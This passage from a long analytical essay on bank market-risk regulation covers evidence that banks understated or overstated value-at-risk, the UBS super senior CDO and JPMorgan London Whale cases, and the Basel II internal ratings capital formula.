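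Other samples gave similar results. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports that Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) also found VaR too high at six large Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005. The Basel Committee surveyed more than 40 banks in nine countries for the second half of 1998. *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection* (Ewerhart, 2002) reports that almost half of them had no exceptions in those six months, whereas an accurate model would have none about 28% of the time.

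Fee income is part of the explanation. The daily profits in the comparison included fees, which can hide a trading loss, but the banks' VaR left them out. Berkowitz and O'Brien could not observe the fees, so they subtracted each bank's entire average profit from its daily results. The average exception rate was then close to 1%. This is a generous adjustment, but it made almost no difference at the three banks with the most cautious figures.

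Several of the most cautious banks also calculated VaR separately for groups of positions, such as currencies and interest rates, and added up the results. This assumes that all the groups lose heavily on the same day. The backtest also encouraged caution, because it penalized banks for too many exceptions but never for too few. The three most cautious banks had less experience with models than the others, and may have left a margin because they doubted their own.

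Ewerhart thought these explanations showed why VaR was inaccurate, but not why a bank that knew its figure was too high didn't scale it down. He attributed the overstatement to adverse selection, which arises when one party cannot tell good counterparties from bad ones. In his model, a supervisor has to keep every bank's chance of failure below a limit, but sees only a noisy signal of each bank's risk. A prudent bank cannot prove that it is prudent, so it trades less and reports more cautiously than it would if the supervisor could see its true risk, and leaves some of its capital unused. Ewerhart therefore wanted regulators to discourage overly cautious reports. He built the model to explain the early studies' findings, so those findings can't also be used to test it.

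Of the 16 exceptions Berkowitz and O'Brien counted in the American data, 14 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. Losses on those days often far exceeded VaR.

### What a bank gained by understating VaR

The capital formula made overstatement expensive and did little to punish understatement. Suppose a desk's daily results follow the normal distribution and the bank reports 70% of its true VaR. The true figure is 2.33 standard deviations, so the bank reports 1.63, and the desk loses more than that on 5.2% of days. This produces about 13 exceptions in 250 days, which puts the bank in the red zone with the maximum multiplier of 4. Its required capital is then

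4 × 0.7 = 2.8 times true VaR,

compared with 3 times for an honest bank in the green zone. The bank has triggered the heaviest surcharge in the schedule and still needs less capital than if it had told the truth.

The maximum multiplier is only a third higher than the minimum, so a bank that reports less than 75% of its true VaR needs less capital than if it had reported accurately, even at the maximum multiplier. Smaller understatements also reduce required capital slightly on average, because the number of exceptions varies by chance. The table below averages the multiplier over all possible numbers of exceptions in a year. It assumes that days are independent, that the supervisor always applies the scheduled increase, and that the bank keeps its model.

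| Share of true VaR reported | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Average multiplier | Required capital as a multiple of true VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 0.0 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.26 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.67 | 2.93 |
| 70% | 12.9 | 3.95 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 30.6 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Reporting 80 or 90% of true VaR saves about 4%, which is little compared with the trouble it would cause. Reporting 50% saves about a third.

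The table leaves out timing, which favours the bank. Required capital starts to fall as soon as the bank reports less risk, but the exceptions take months to accumulate. By the time the multiplier rises, the bank may have earned profits or found willing investors. Begley and colleagues see the bank's decision mainly as a trade-off between saving capital today, when it is scarce, and facing a possible surcharge later, when capital may be cheaper to raise.

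The supervisor's power to withdraw approval of the bank's model could still deter the bank. If the standardised approach requires much more capital, losing the model would wipe out the savings. The deterrent therefore depends on whether the bank expects its supervisor to withdraw approval, which the formula does not determine.

According to Ewerhart, Lucas (2001) had also calculated that banks should tend to understate their risk, as had Ewerhart in earlier work. Ewerhart attributed this to high trading profits and weak penalties. So around 2001 the calculations implied that banks would understate their risk, but the data showed them overstating it. Both could be right if most banks had plenty of capital in those years and little reason to economise on it.

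### The reversal in 2007

Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Until June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Yet over the whole period, only one bank's exception rate differed statistically significantly from 1%.

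A bank's VaR can produce the right number of exceptions over five years and still be wrong in every one of them. For example, a bank might report a 99% VaR of $10 million every day for five years. In the first four years its daily results have a standard deviation of $2 million, so its true VaR is $4.7 million and it has practically no exceptions. In the fifth year the standard deviation rises to $6 million and the true VaR to $14 million. The bank now loses more than $10 million on 4.8% of days, or about 12 times in the year. Twelve exceptions in 1,250 days is just under the expected 1%, so the five-year record looks excellent. But the bank reported more than double its true VaR for four years and almost 30% too little in the fifth, when its losses were largest.

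The official backtest covers one year, so it would eventually flag this bank. But the fifth exception would come about five months into the bad year, and the supervisor might not count it until the end of the quarter. The bank's caution in the first four years also doesn't build up a reserve for the fifth year, because required capital is based on recent VaR and the bank can pay out any capital above the requirement during the calm years.

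The multiplier was supposed to cover errors of this kind. At O'Brien and Szerszen's three better banks, average VaR during the crisis was 40 to 70% of the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days, so tripling it still gave 1.2 to 2.1 times that loss. At the two worst banks, VaR was no more than 30% of that loss, so tripling it gave at most 0.9 times the loss and left no cushion.

O'Brien and Szerszen blame VaR's slow adjustment. The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past prices, about three years on average, and updated those prices with a lag of around a month. In the autumn of 2007, a three-year sample still consisted mostly of calm days. Between 40 and 60% of the variation in the size of the banks' daily gains and losses occurred over periods of a week or less, whereas most of the variation in VaR occurred over periods longer than three months.

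O'Brien and Szerszen tested a simpler method, a GARCH model fitted to each bank's past trading results without using data on what the bank held. A GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's volatility from its recent level and the size of the latest surprise. It also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found in the earlier data that such a model produced lower VaRs on average, and that losses beyond those VaRs were no larger. A bank could not run its trading on this model, because it doesn't show which positions create the risk, but it would have been an easy and useful check on the official figure.

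These studies also bear on Daníelsson's fear that banks with similar models would all sell at once. Berkowitz and O'Brien found no common pattern in the VaRs of the six banks they studied, even in the autumn of 1998. O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaRs did rise together in the later crisis, but over months, and they doubt that such a slow rise could have set off sudden joint selling.

### Exceptions after a bank lost capital

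If banks understate VaR to save capital, they should do it most when they are short of capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exceptions by hand from the financial reports of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their sample has 497 observations from 2002 to 2013, each covering one bank for one quarter.

Exception counts are better evidence of misreporting than the level of VaR. A bank short of capital may cut its positions or gamble to recover its losses, and either choice changes its actual risk, so a low VaR doesn't prove that the bank underreported. But if the bank doubles its positions and accurately reports twice the VaR, losses still exceed VaR on one day in a hundred. The exception count changes only when reported VaR moves away from actual risk. The method misses trades like the one in Daníelsson's option example, which lower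 VaR without adding exceptions.

A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, which is close, but some individual years were further off.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank-quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
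| Whole sample | 0.54 |

Begley and colleagues then sorted each bank's quarters by its equity at the start of the quarter, relative to the bank's own average. Banks averaged 1.17 exceptions in the quarters that began with the lowest equity and 0.15 in those that began with the highest.

This comparison could reflect the crisis, when equity was low everywhere and every bank's model performed poorly. The main test therefore removes the effects of anything constant about each bank, such as the skill of its modellers, and anything common to all banks in a given quarter, such as a market crash. A fall in equity of one standard deviation still led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. (The two figures match by coincidence.) A fall of that size is large, and would take the median bank in the sample from equity of 5.2% of assets to about 3.2%.

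Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank understates its VaR by about 20%. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Adding 1.17 exceptions to the expected 0.63 makes 1.8 in 63 days, or 2.9% of days. If daily profits and losses are normally distributed, that rate implies a reported VaR of 1.90 standard deviations, which is 18% below the correct 2.33.

In 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged $1,667 million at these banks, or 4.1% of their core capital. Understating VaR by 20% would have cut the average bank's charge by about $330 million, less than 1% of its core capital. At the most exposed bank, where the charge was 13.3% of core capital, the cut would have been close to 3% of core capital. The effect was concentrated in banks that had large trading operations relative to their equity before the crisis. It was also stronger after a bank's share price had dropped,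 when selling new shares is least attractive, and strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

### Slow models or low reports

A sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still deny that any bank understated its risk on purpose. Banks that were badly prepared for the crisis would have lost capital and had poor models at the same time. Controlling for effects shared by all banks in a quarter does not rule out this explanation, because poor preparation is specific to certain banks in certain quarters.

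Begley and colleagues' cleverest answer uses the boundary between the green and yellow zones. At the start of each quarter, they counted a bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer can expect to finish the year in the green zone if it reports accurately, so it has a strong reason to avoid further exceptions. A bank with four or more will probably end up in the yellow zone. It will face the supervisor's questions whatever it does, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. The incentive to avoid exceptions therefore drops abruptly between three and four, even though model quality should not change abruptly there.

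Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, those below the boundary had 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter and those above it had 2.48, almost five times as many. Moving the boundary to artificial points produced no meaningful results, which suggests that the real boundary matters.

The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The whole sample contains only 24 bank-quarters in the yellow group. Also, a bank that has had six exceptions in nine months probably has a worse model than a bank that has had two, so we would expect it to have more exceptions next quarter even if both are honest. When Begley and colleagues restricted the full regression to the 67 observations nearest the boundary, the plain difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, though low equity was still associated with more exceptions above the boundary than below it.

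Their other checks weaken the rival explanation. The link between equity and exceptions remains when they drop 2007, the year the crisis caused losses beyond what the models predicted, and when they control for how sensitive each bank's shares were to mortgage securities. Controlling for exceptions in the previous quarter, which could indicate an outdated model, reduces the effect by about 25% but does not eliminate it. Reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility at banks with low equity, as it would if those banks were choosing low-volatility inputs, though this result is only weakly significant.

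O'Brien and Szerszen, however, applied historical simulation mechanically to each bank's own trading results over the previous two years, using a formula that nobody had tuned to save capital. During the crisis, losses exceeded the formula's VaR about as often as they exceeded the VaRs reported by the three better banks, so a lag in the data alone could explain exception rates as high as theirs. The two worst banks had more exceptions than the formula. Their VaR barely rose as losses mounted, which could mean either that their models were very poor or that they deliberately held VaR down. The Federal Reserve's data are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these two banks also had the least capital.

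Slow models probably caused much of the jump in exceptions, and banks short of capital probably added to it. Begley and colleagues' result depends heavily on a single crisis. When they leave out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the effect of equity is indistinguishable from zero once they account for differences between banks and quarters. We would also expect this if banks understate VaR only when capital is very scarce, but data from the calm years can't confirm that explanation.

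### Three modelling choices and their effect on VaR

Begley and colleagues could not see how each bank's model worked. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined the models in as much detail as public reports allow. For 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019, they recorded three choices that the rules left open and compared them with reported VaR.

| Choice | Reported VaR |
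|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation instead of other methods | 10% higher |
| Ten-day VaR scaled up from one day instead of calculated directly | 13% higher |
| More than the minimum one year of past data | 50% higher |

These are their most conservative estimates. The length of the data sample matters most. If a longer sample raises VaR by 50%, a bank that switches to the one-year minimum cuts its VaR, and the capital based on it, by a third. In calm times the shorter sample leaves out the last crisis. The switch is unlikely to raise the bank's multiplier, since Mariathasan and colleagues found that outside periods of high volatility the lower figures did not lead to frequent backtesting exceptions.

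Mariathasan and colleagues also found that banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make what they class as conservative choices. These banks were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation and less likely to use extra data, which fits the idea that they were saving capital. They were also less likely to calculate ten-day VaR directly, which fits that idea badly. The alternative, scaling up from one day, gives a higher VaR on the researchers' own estimates, so a bank trying to save capital should have calculated ten-day VaR directly. Perhaps these banks just preferred the easier calculation.

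Banks did not choose their methods at random, so some of the differences in VaR may come from their portfolios. Gizycki and Hereford (1998), as Ewerhart reports, avoided this problem by asking 22 financial firms in Australia to calculate VaR for the same artificial portfolios. The answers varied widely but showed no significant correlation with the type of method. This weakens the case that Monte Carlo simulation itself gives higher figures, but it has little bearing on the effect of using longer data series.

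*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the version of the study due to appear in a journal, adds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk. If this finding holds up, it answers the objection that these banks reported less risk because they had less of it. A bank with an approved model could use any of the methods in the study, so it could lower its VaR this way without breaking a rule.

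### Audits, penalties and honest reports

Economists have also asked what would make honest reporting a bank's best policy. If a false report saves a bank $1 million and the bank has a 4% chance of being penalized for it, the penalty has to be at least $25 million. Supervisors can raise the chance of detection, raise the penalty, or reduce how much a bank saves by understating its risk.

Prescott (2004), as summarised by Mariathasan and colleagues, emphasised basing audits on what banks report. A supervisor with few inspectors can concentrate on the banks that claim to be safe, since no bank gains by pretending to be riskier than it is. Blum (2008) suggested a separate minimum capital requirement based on total assets, which limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by reporting low risk. Both papers were about loans, but the same reasoning applies to trading.

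Colliard (2019) weighed the cost of audits against the benefit of capital rules that respond to risk. If audits are expensive enough, a cruder rule that relies less on banks' reports may be better. He also argued that a national supervisor who ignores losses in other countries has more reason to tolerate a biased model, because its own banks benefit from the lower capital requirement while foreigners bear part of the risk.

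Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, worked out which combination of capital requirements and penalties would lead a bank to report truthfully. In the simplest version, where the bank cares only about averages, suppose that it reports a probability of failure w, needs capital K(w), and pays a penalty T(w) if its investment fails. Its true probability of failure is p, so the expected cost of its report is

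K(w) + p × T(w).

The bank picks the report that minimizes this. A higher w raises K, so T has to fall as w rises, or every bank would claim to be safe. For example, suppose a "risky" report requires $2 million more capital than a "safe" one, and risky banks fail with a probability of 4% and safe banks with 1%. The penalty after a failure must then be at least $50 million higher for a bank that had called itself safe, or risky banks will lie. It must also be no more than $200 million higher, or safe banks will call themselves risky to escape it. Fear of the penalty may therefore also have led honest banks to overstate their VaR.

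In the model, penalties are also limited because a failed bank can't pay more than it has, so supervisors can't simply raise the fine until no bank lies. Cuoco and Liu's favourable assessment of the 1996 rule similarly depends on the threat of higher future capital requirements being strong enough.

Sizova studied how the actual penalties affected 19 banks from 2002 to 2016. Banks facing higher penalties were more likely to switch to a model that required more capital, but the effect was small, and the new models performed worse afterwards. She concluded that the penalties gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models, and also an incentive to underreport risk.

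Begley and colleagues proposed two changes based on their results. The first is to make the penalty depend on how scarce capital is, both at the bank and across the banking sector, because a fixed surcharge deters underreporting least when a bank is short of capital. This would counter the bank's stronger incentive to underreport risk at such times, but it would also require more capital from weak banks during a crisis. The second is to compare each bank's exceptions with the average at other banks in the same quarter, so that a market shock that surprises everyone does not count as misconduct. The comparison works only if the other banks report honestly or use different models. Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks' modelling choices have been converging, and comparing banks will not reveal a flaw they share.

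## 2006 to 2012: how UBS and JPMorgan lowered their measured risk

Exception counts can suggest that banks understated their risk, but they can't show who made which decision, or why. Investigators obtained that evidence after two large losses. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by American mortgages. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives. UBS kept its VaR model and built up positions that the model treated as nearly riskless. JPMorgan's portfolio had already breached its VaR limit when the bank adopted a new model that showed half the risk.

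### Mortgage securities that added nothing to VaR

The largest losses at UBS came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank makes a CDO by pooling mortgage-backed securities and dividing the pool into slices called tranches. Losses on the mortgages fall on the lowest tranche first and reach each higher tranche only after the one below it is wiped out. The top tranche, called super senior, ranked above the other tranches rated AAA, the best credit rating. It seemed almost free of risk and paid very little interest, so it was hard to sell to outside investors.

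UBS's CDO desk therefore kept the super senior tranches of the CDOs it assembled, and it bought more from third parties. Those purchases made up $20.8 billion of the $50 billion it held, according to passages from the bank's April 2008 report to shareholders quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. This suggests that UBS did not hold the tranches simply because it could not sell them.

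The desk hedged many of these tranches by buying protection against the first part of any loss, typically 2 to 4% of the face value. Its analysts had studied past price movements and concluded that this would cover any loss the bank might suffer, so the desk treated the positions as fully hedged. If N is the face value, d the percentage fall in price and h the percentage protected, the bank's loss is

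N × max(0, d − h).

Suppose h is 3%, and the price fell by more than 3% in fewer than 1% of the ten-day periods in the past data. The 99% VaR is then zero for any N. The table applies the formula to two holdings, in billions of dollars.

| Fall in price | Loss on $10bn, unhedged | Loss on $10bn, hedged | Loss on $50bn, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
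| 43% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 20.0 |

The hedge removes the small losses, which are the only ones in the data, and leaves most of the large ones. It works like the option trades that Daníelsson described, except that buying protection does not itself make a crash more costly. The danger grew because the desk could increase N without increasing VaR.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of its investigation, confirms that UBS regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so they dropped out of the main internal risk reports. Senior managers received figures net of hedges, and a position counted as hedged if it was protected against a loss of the first 2 to 4% of its value, so the unprotected 96 to 98% was also left out of the totals.

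UBS also hedged individual tranches with guarantees from specialist bond insurers. An insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when those CDOs lose value, which is when the bank needs it to pay. UBS relied mainly on its own credit ratings of the insurers and did not account for this link.

### Why the desk held so many

Super senior tranches paid so little that they were worth holding only in large amounts. A desk that keeps 0.2% a year after funding and hedging costs earns $2 million on $1 billion of securities and $100 million on $50 billion. UBS had few rules that made large holdings expensive.

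As a desk grows, it normally needs more capital, more funding and more room under its risk limits. The positions needed little regulatory capital because of their ratings. UBS lent to all its businesses on the same favourable terms, based on the group's strong credit rating, without considering the riskiness of what they bought with the money. Positions with no VaR also used none of the VaR limit.

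UBS's board had set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank while keeping a conservative appetite for risk. Management repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits and for particular loans to heavily indebted companies, and the bank preferred securities that it believed it could sell quickly. In a bank with high profit targets and tight limits, a business that reports profit and almost no risk will tend to expand, even if nobody set out to find a flaw in the risk measure.

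The measure also led the desk's managers to believe that completing a CDO and keeping its largest, least saleable piece reduced the bank's risk. UBS held mortgage securities unhedged while it was collecting them for a new CDO. Once it had packaged them, it kept the top tranche and bought the hedge.

Some of UBS's competitors began cutting back in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's holdings grew in the first half of 2007. At the end of May, its fixed-income managers predicted in a paper that there would be more growth and that they would need substantially higher VaR limits.

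### The warnings at UBS

A simple dollar total would have revealed the problem. Most of UBS's business lines had no limit on the face value of such positions, and the bank had no hard limit on the size of its balance sheet. Senior managers had discussed the balance sheet's rapid growth since 2005, but in March 2007 a group risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being. UBS introduced them only in the middle of that year. The managers trusted the more refined risk measures enough to think a crude limit was unnecessary.

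Stress tests were supposed to cover what VaR left out, but UBS based its scenarios on historical statistics as well. Its staff had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic. Because both measures relied on the same data from a calm period, the stress tests added little protection.

UBS's internal auditors also gave a warning. Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business that UBS had set up, lost money on similar securities, and UBS closed it. When the auditors discussed those losses with a risk committee, they pointed out that the tranches beneath a super senior tranche can be wiped out suddenly, so its AAA rating did not mean the same thing as a government bond's. The committee asked for a thorough analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

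UBS's research analysts published pessimistic research on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. They questioned whether models could value the securities at all, or whether traders should rely on market indices. But they did not expect losses on the AAA tranches, so even a manager who read their research closely might have kept the super senior positions.

Approval also came too late to limit the total, because staff approved the partial hedges one transaction at a time, after the desk had acquired the tranche. The Commission thought a review of the whole business might have led to a ceiling on its size. The bank was preparing one in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

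### What UBS lost, and whether anyone intended it

UBS wrote down $21.7 billion on the super senior tranches, about 43% of the $50 billion it had held. A 4% hedge on every tranche would have paid out at most $2 billion. The partially hedged tranches accounted for about 63% of the super senior losses up to the end of 2007.

UBS's other losses show that it relied on ratings well beyond one desk. The unit that managed the bank's spare cash held about $30 billion of highly rated asset-backed securities, which it expected it could sell within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on securities meant to serve as its liquidity reserve. Banks had criticised the capital rule's ten-day horizon as too long, but it would have been far too short for these securities.

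The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. It thought the managers trusted their hedges, and pointed out that they kept buying in the second quarter of 2007. UBS gave a similar explanation but put more weight on incentives. It blamed over-reliance on credit ratings, a culture of maximising revenue and an unbalanced pay system, according to Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings*. UBS also admitted in its report that risk controllers had not sufficiently challenged the CDO desk as its holdings grew, according to Lanka Business Online.

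UBS deliberately bought the positions and hedged only a small part of them, but the record suggests that it misjudged how dangerous they were. This makes it a borderline case of gaming, because the people responsible seem to have thought that actual risk had fallen along with measured risk. The Commission still ruled that UBS's failure to assess and limit these risks was a grave omission that violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct.

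The finding on intent deserves some caution. The Commission based its investigation partly on the bank's own inquiry, which UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared with outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. That inquiry was not meant to establish individual responsibility. The Commission also conceded that supervisors had missed the danger, so it had some reason to favour an account in which nobody could have foreseen it. The Commission's full report to UBS is confidential.

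### JPMorgan's credit portfolio

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. From 2006 it also built a portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays the buyer if a borrower defaults. The bank said the portfolio protected it against a general rise in defaults. The fullest accounts of what happened next are two reports from 2013, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and a report by a task force of the bank's own managers.

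In December 2011 the bank's management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets ahead of stricter international capital rules. The simplest way was to close positions, but the traders estimated that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost roughly $500 million. So they kept most of their positions and added others in the opposite direction, mainly by selling protection on an index of financially strong companies while still holding protection on weaker ones. The fees from the new contracts also helped pay for the old ones.

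Offsetting trades can reduce risk, but how far they do so depends on how closely the two sides move together. If the sides have daily standard deviations of a and b and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the combined result is

√(a² + b² − 2ρab).

Suppose the long and short sides of a position each have a standard deviation of $100 million. If the correlation between them is 0.95, the combined position has a standard deviation of $32 million. If the correlation falls to 0.6, that rises to $89 million, even though the positions haven't changed. A model that assumes a high correlation therefore gives a desk an incentive to enlarge both sides instead of closing them.

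The portfolio grew from a net $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. These figures are the face values of the contracts, not the amounts the bank expected to lose. The portfolio was now so large that the traders could not leave the market without moving prices against themselves. Other traders noticed, and the press nicknamed the man behind the positions "the London Whale".

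The instruction to cut risk-weighted assets was legitimate, and there is no sign in the record that senior managers wanted the risk to grow. The traders deliberately avoided the reliable but expensive way to make the cut. They expected their alternative to lower the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, but it ended up raising them.

### The limit breach and the new model

In January 2012 the credit portfolio pushed both the office's VaR and the whole bank's VaR over their limits. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight.

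The limits applied to a one-day VaR at the 95% level, which the bank also published, and not to the ten-day, 99% VaR in the capital formula, so halving the one-day figure did not automatically halve required capital. But it ended the breach, which was the main reason for anyone outside the office to ask questions.

An easy way to check whether a bank lowered its measured risk by changing models is to rerun the old model. For the same positions on the same day, JPMorgan's old model gave twice the risk of the new one. This test would have found nothing at UBS, which kept its model and bought assets that the model rated as safe. Changing the model can also lower measured risk immediately on everything a bank already owns, whereas changing positions takes time and requires trades that leave a record.

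JPMorgan had been developing the new model for months before the breach. Its staff thought the old one overstated risk, and the bank wanted a better method for the coming capital rules. A lower risk estimate does not by itself prove bad faith, but the emails that the subcommittee published show that staff expected the new model to end the breaches and were keen to have it in time. The bank's task force found that staff had pressed the internal reviewers to hurry, and that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result.

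The flaws were serious. The model's author had never built a VaR model before. It ran on a chain of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to express a change in a rate as a share of the average of the old and new rates:

(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. This halves every change, so it halves volatility. The task force was unsure how many instruments the mistake affected or how much it lowered total VaR, so it may not explain the whole fall.

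Part of the reduction in VaR came from a spreadsheet error, and nobody has shown that it was deliberate. But staff wanted a model that produced a lower figure, and that pressure made an error in this direction more likely to go uncorrected. If the error had doubled VaR, it would have worsened the limit breach, and the traders would have looked for the cause. Because it lowered VaR, the people closest to the model had little reason to check it.

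On 13 April 2012 the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

### The other measures at JPMorgan

The office also used other risk measures besides VaR, and these were triggering warnings. Between January and April 2012, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. One limit capped how much the portfolio's value could change if the cost of credit protection rose by a hundredth of a percentage point, and by mid-April the portfolio exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Staff argued that this measure was misleading for a portfolio that both bought and sold credit protection, and proposed a different one.

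Another measure, required by the new capital rules, estimated losses over a full year in extremely bad conditions. In early 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion, almost exactly what the bank went on to lose. The office's senior market risk officer dismissed the result as "garbage". The match was partly luck, since the measure was not a forecast, but the bank should have investigated why the estimate had risen so quickly.

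Even the old VaR model was a poor guide to the eventual loss. Its $132 million becomes about $2.1 billion when scaled to a year of 250 trading days by the square-root rule. The old model was useful because it had a limit attached. If the bank had kept the model, senior managers would have continued to see that the limit was breached while the portfolio was a third of its later size.

These measures did not stop the trade. When it crossed a limit, staff mostly discussed the limit itself. They could raise the limit, question the calculation or replace the measure, all of which were easier than selling at a loss. The limits also applied to the investment office as a whole, and the credit portfolio had no limit on its own size, the same gap UBS had left for its mortgage tranches. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, received routine reports of breaches,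 and the subcommittee criticised it for not investigating them.

JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) said the office had shown poor judgement, execution and escalation of problems in the first quarter, and that scrutiny had not kept pace with the business. This explains how the trade escaped control, but does little to explain why staff worked so hard to change the measures.

### False prices and the final loss

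In March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop. By then some of them were also valuing the positions too favourably. Dealers usually quote a range of prices for such contracts, and the office had normally used the middle. As losses mounted, the traders moved towards whichever end of the range made the loss look smaller. Each price could still fall inside the quoted range, but on a portfolio this large the differences added up. The bank later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

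The evidence of intent is stronger at this step than at any other, and the step did not involve choosing a model or a position. JPMorgan itself said that traders might have been trying to avoid showing the full loss. American prosecutors charged two former employees in 2013 but dropped the charges in 2017, so no criminal trial tested the evidence.

On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed that it had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. It stated in the same filing that its disclosure controls had been effective, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. The loss grew to about $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

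The obvious weakness of the task force's account is that it came from the bank's own managers. Wall Street On Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon’s Failures* quotes their warning that regulators might see the facts differently and their statement that they had drawn no legal conclusions. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that their verdict on Dimon matched his own. They did find that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as the finance magazine CFO reported. But the task force had little reason to invent a spreadsheet error that embarrassed the bank, and the subcommittee could quote emails about the staff's motives that were written before anyone knew how large the loss would be.

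## 2007 to 2022: banks' own default estimates and the risk weights they produced

Lending is the main business of most banks, and a bank's estimate of the risk on a loan is harder to check than its VaR. A trading desk's daily results test its VaR about 250 times a year, but a bank that puts a company's chance of default at 0.1% a year can only wait to see whether the company defaults. Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004 and Germany introduced in 2007, still let large banks use such estimates to set the capital they held against their loans.

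### From a default estimate to a risk weight

Basel II gave banks two ways to weight their loans. Under the standardised approach, a loan to a company without an external credit rating kept the 100% weight of 1988. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the weight depended on four numbers:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover after a default
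- the exposure at default, the amount the borrower owes at that point
- the maturity, the remaining life of the loan in years

In the foundation version of the approach, the bank estimated only the PD and the regulator fixed the other values. In the advanced version, the bank estimated all four.

The bank puts these numbers into a formula written by the Committee. The formula treats each borrower's fortunes as depending partly on the state of the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. It works out what share of borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. Capital has to cover the loss in that year, minus the loss expected in an average year, which the rules handle separately through provisions. For each euro of exposure, the required capital K is

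K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × MA.

This is a rearrangement of the version in OpenAfterHours' *firb calculation*, part of the documentation for a capital calculator. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2019) defines N as the cumulative normal distribution and G as its inverse. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. For large companies, the formula in OpenAfterHours' *Corporate Exposures* simplifies to

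R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD),

so R is close to 24% for the safest companies and falls towards 12% for the riskiest. MA is an adjustment for maturity M, which raises capital on longer loans because a borrower can weaken without defaulting:

MA = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The table works through a €100 million loan to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

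| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | €6.31m | €4.40m |
| Expected loss, which is subtracted | €0.45m | €0.23m |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital | €7.39m | €5.57m |
| Risk weight (capital × 12.5, as a share of the loan) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

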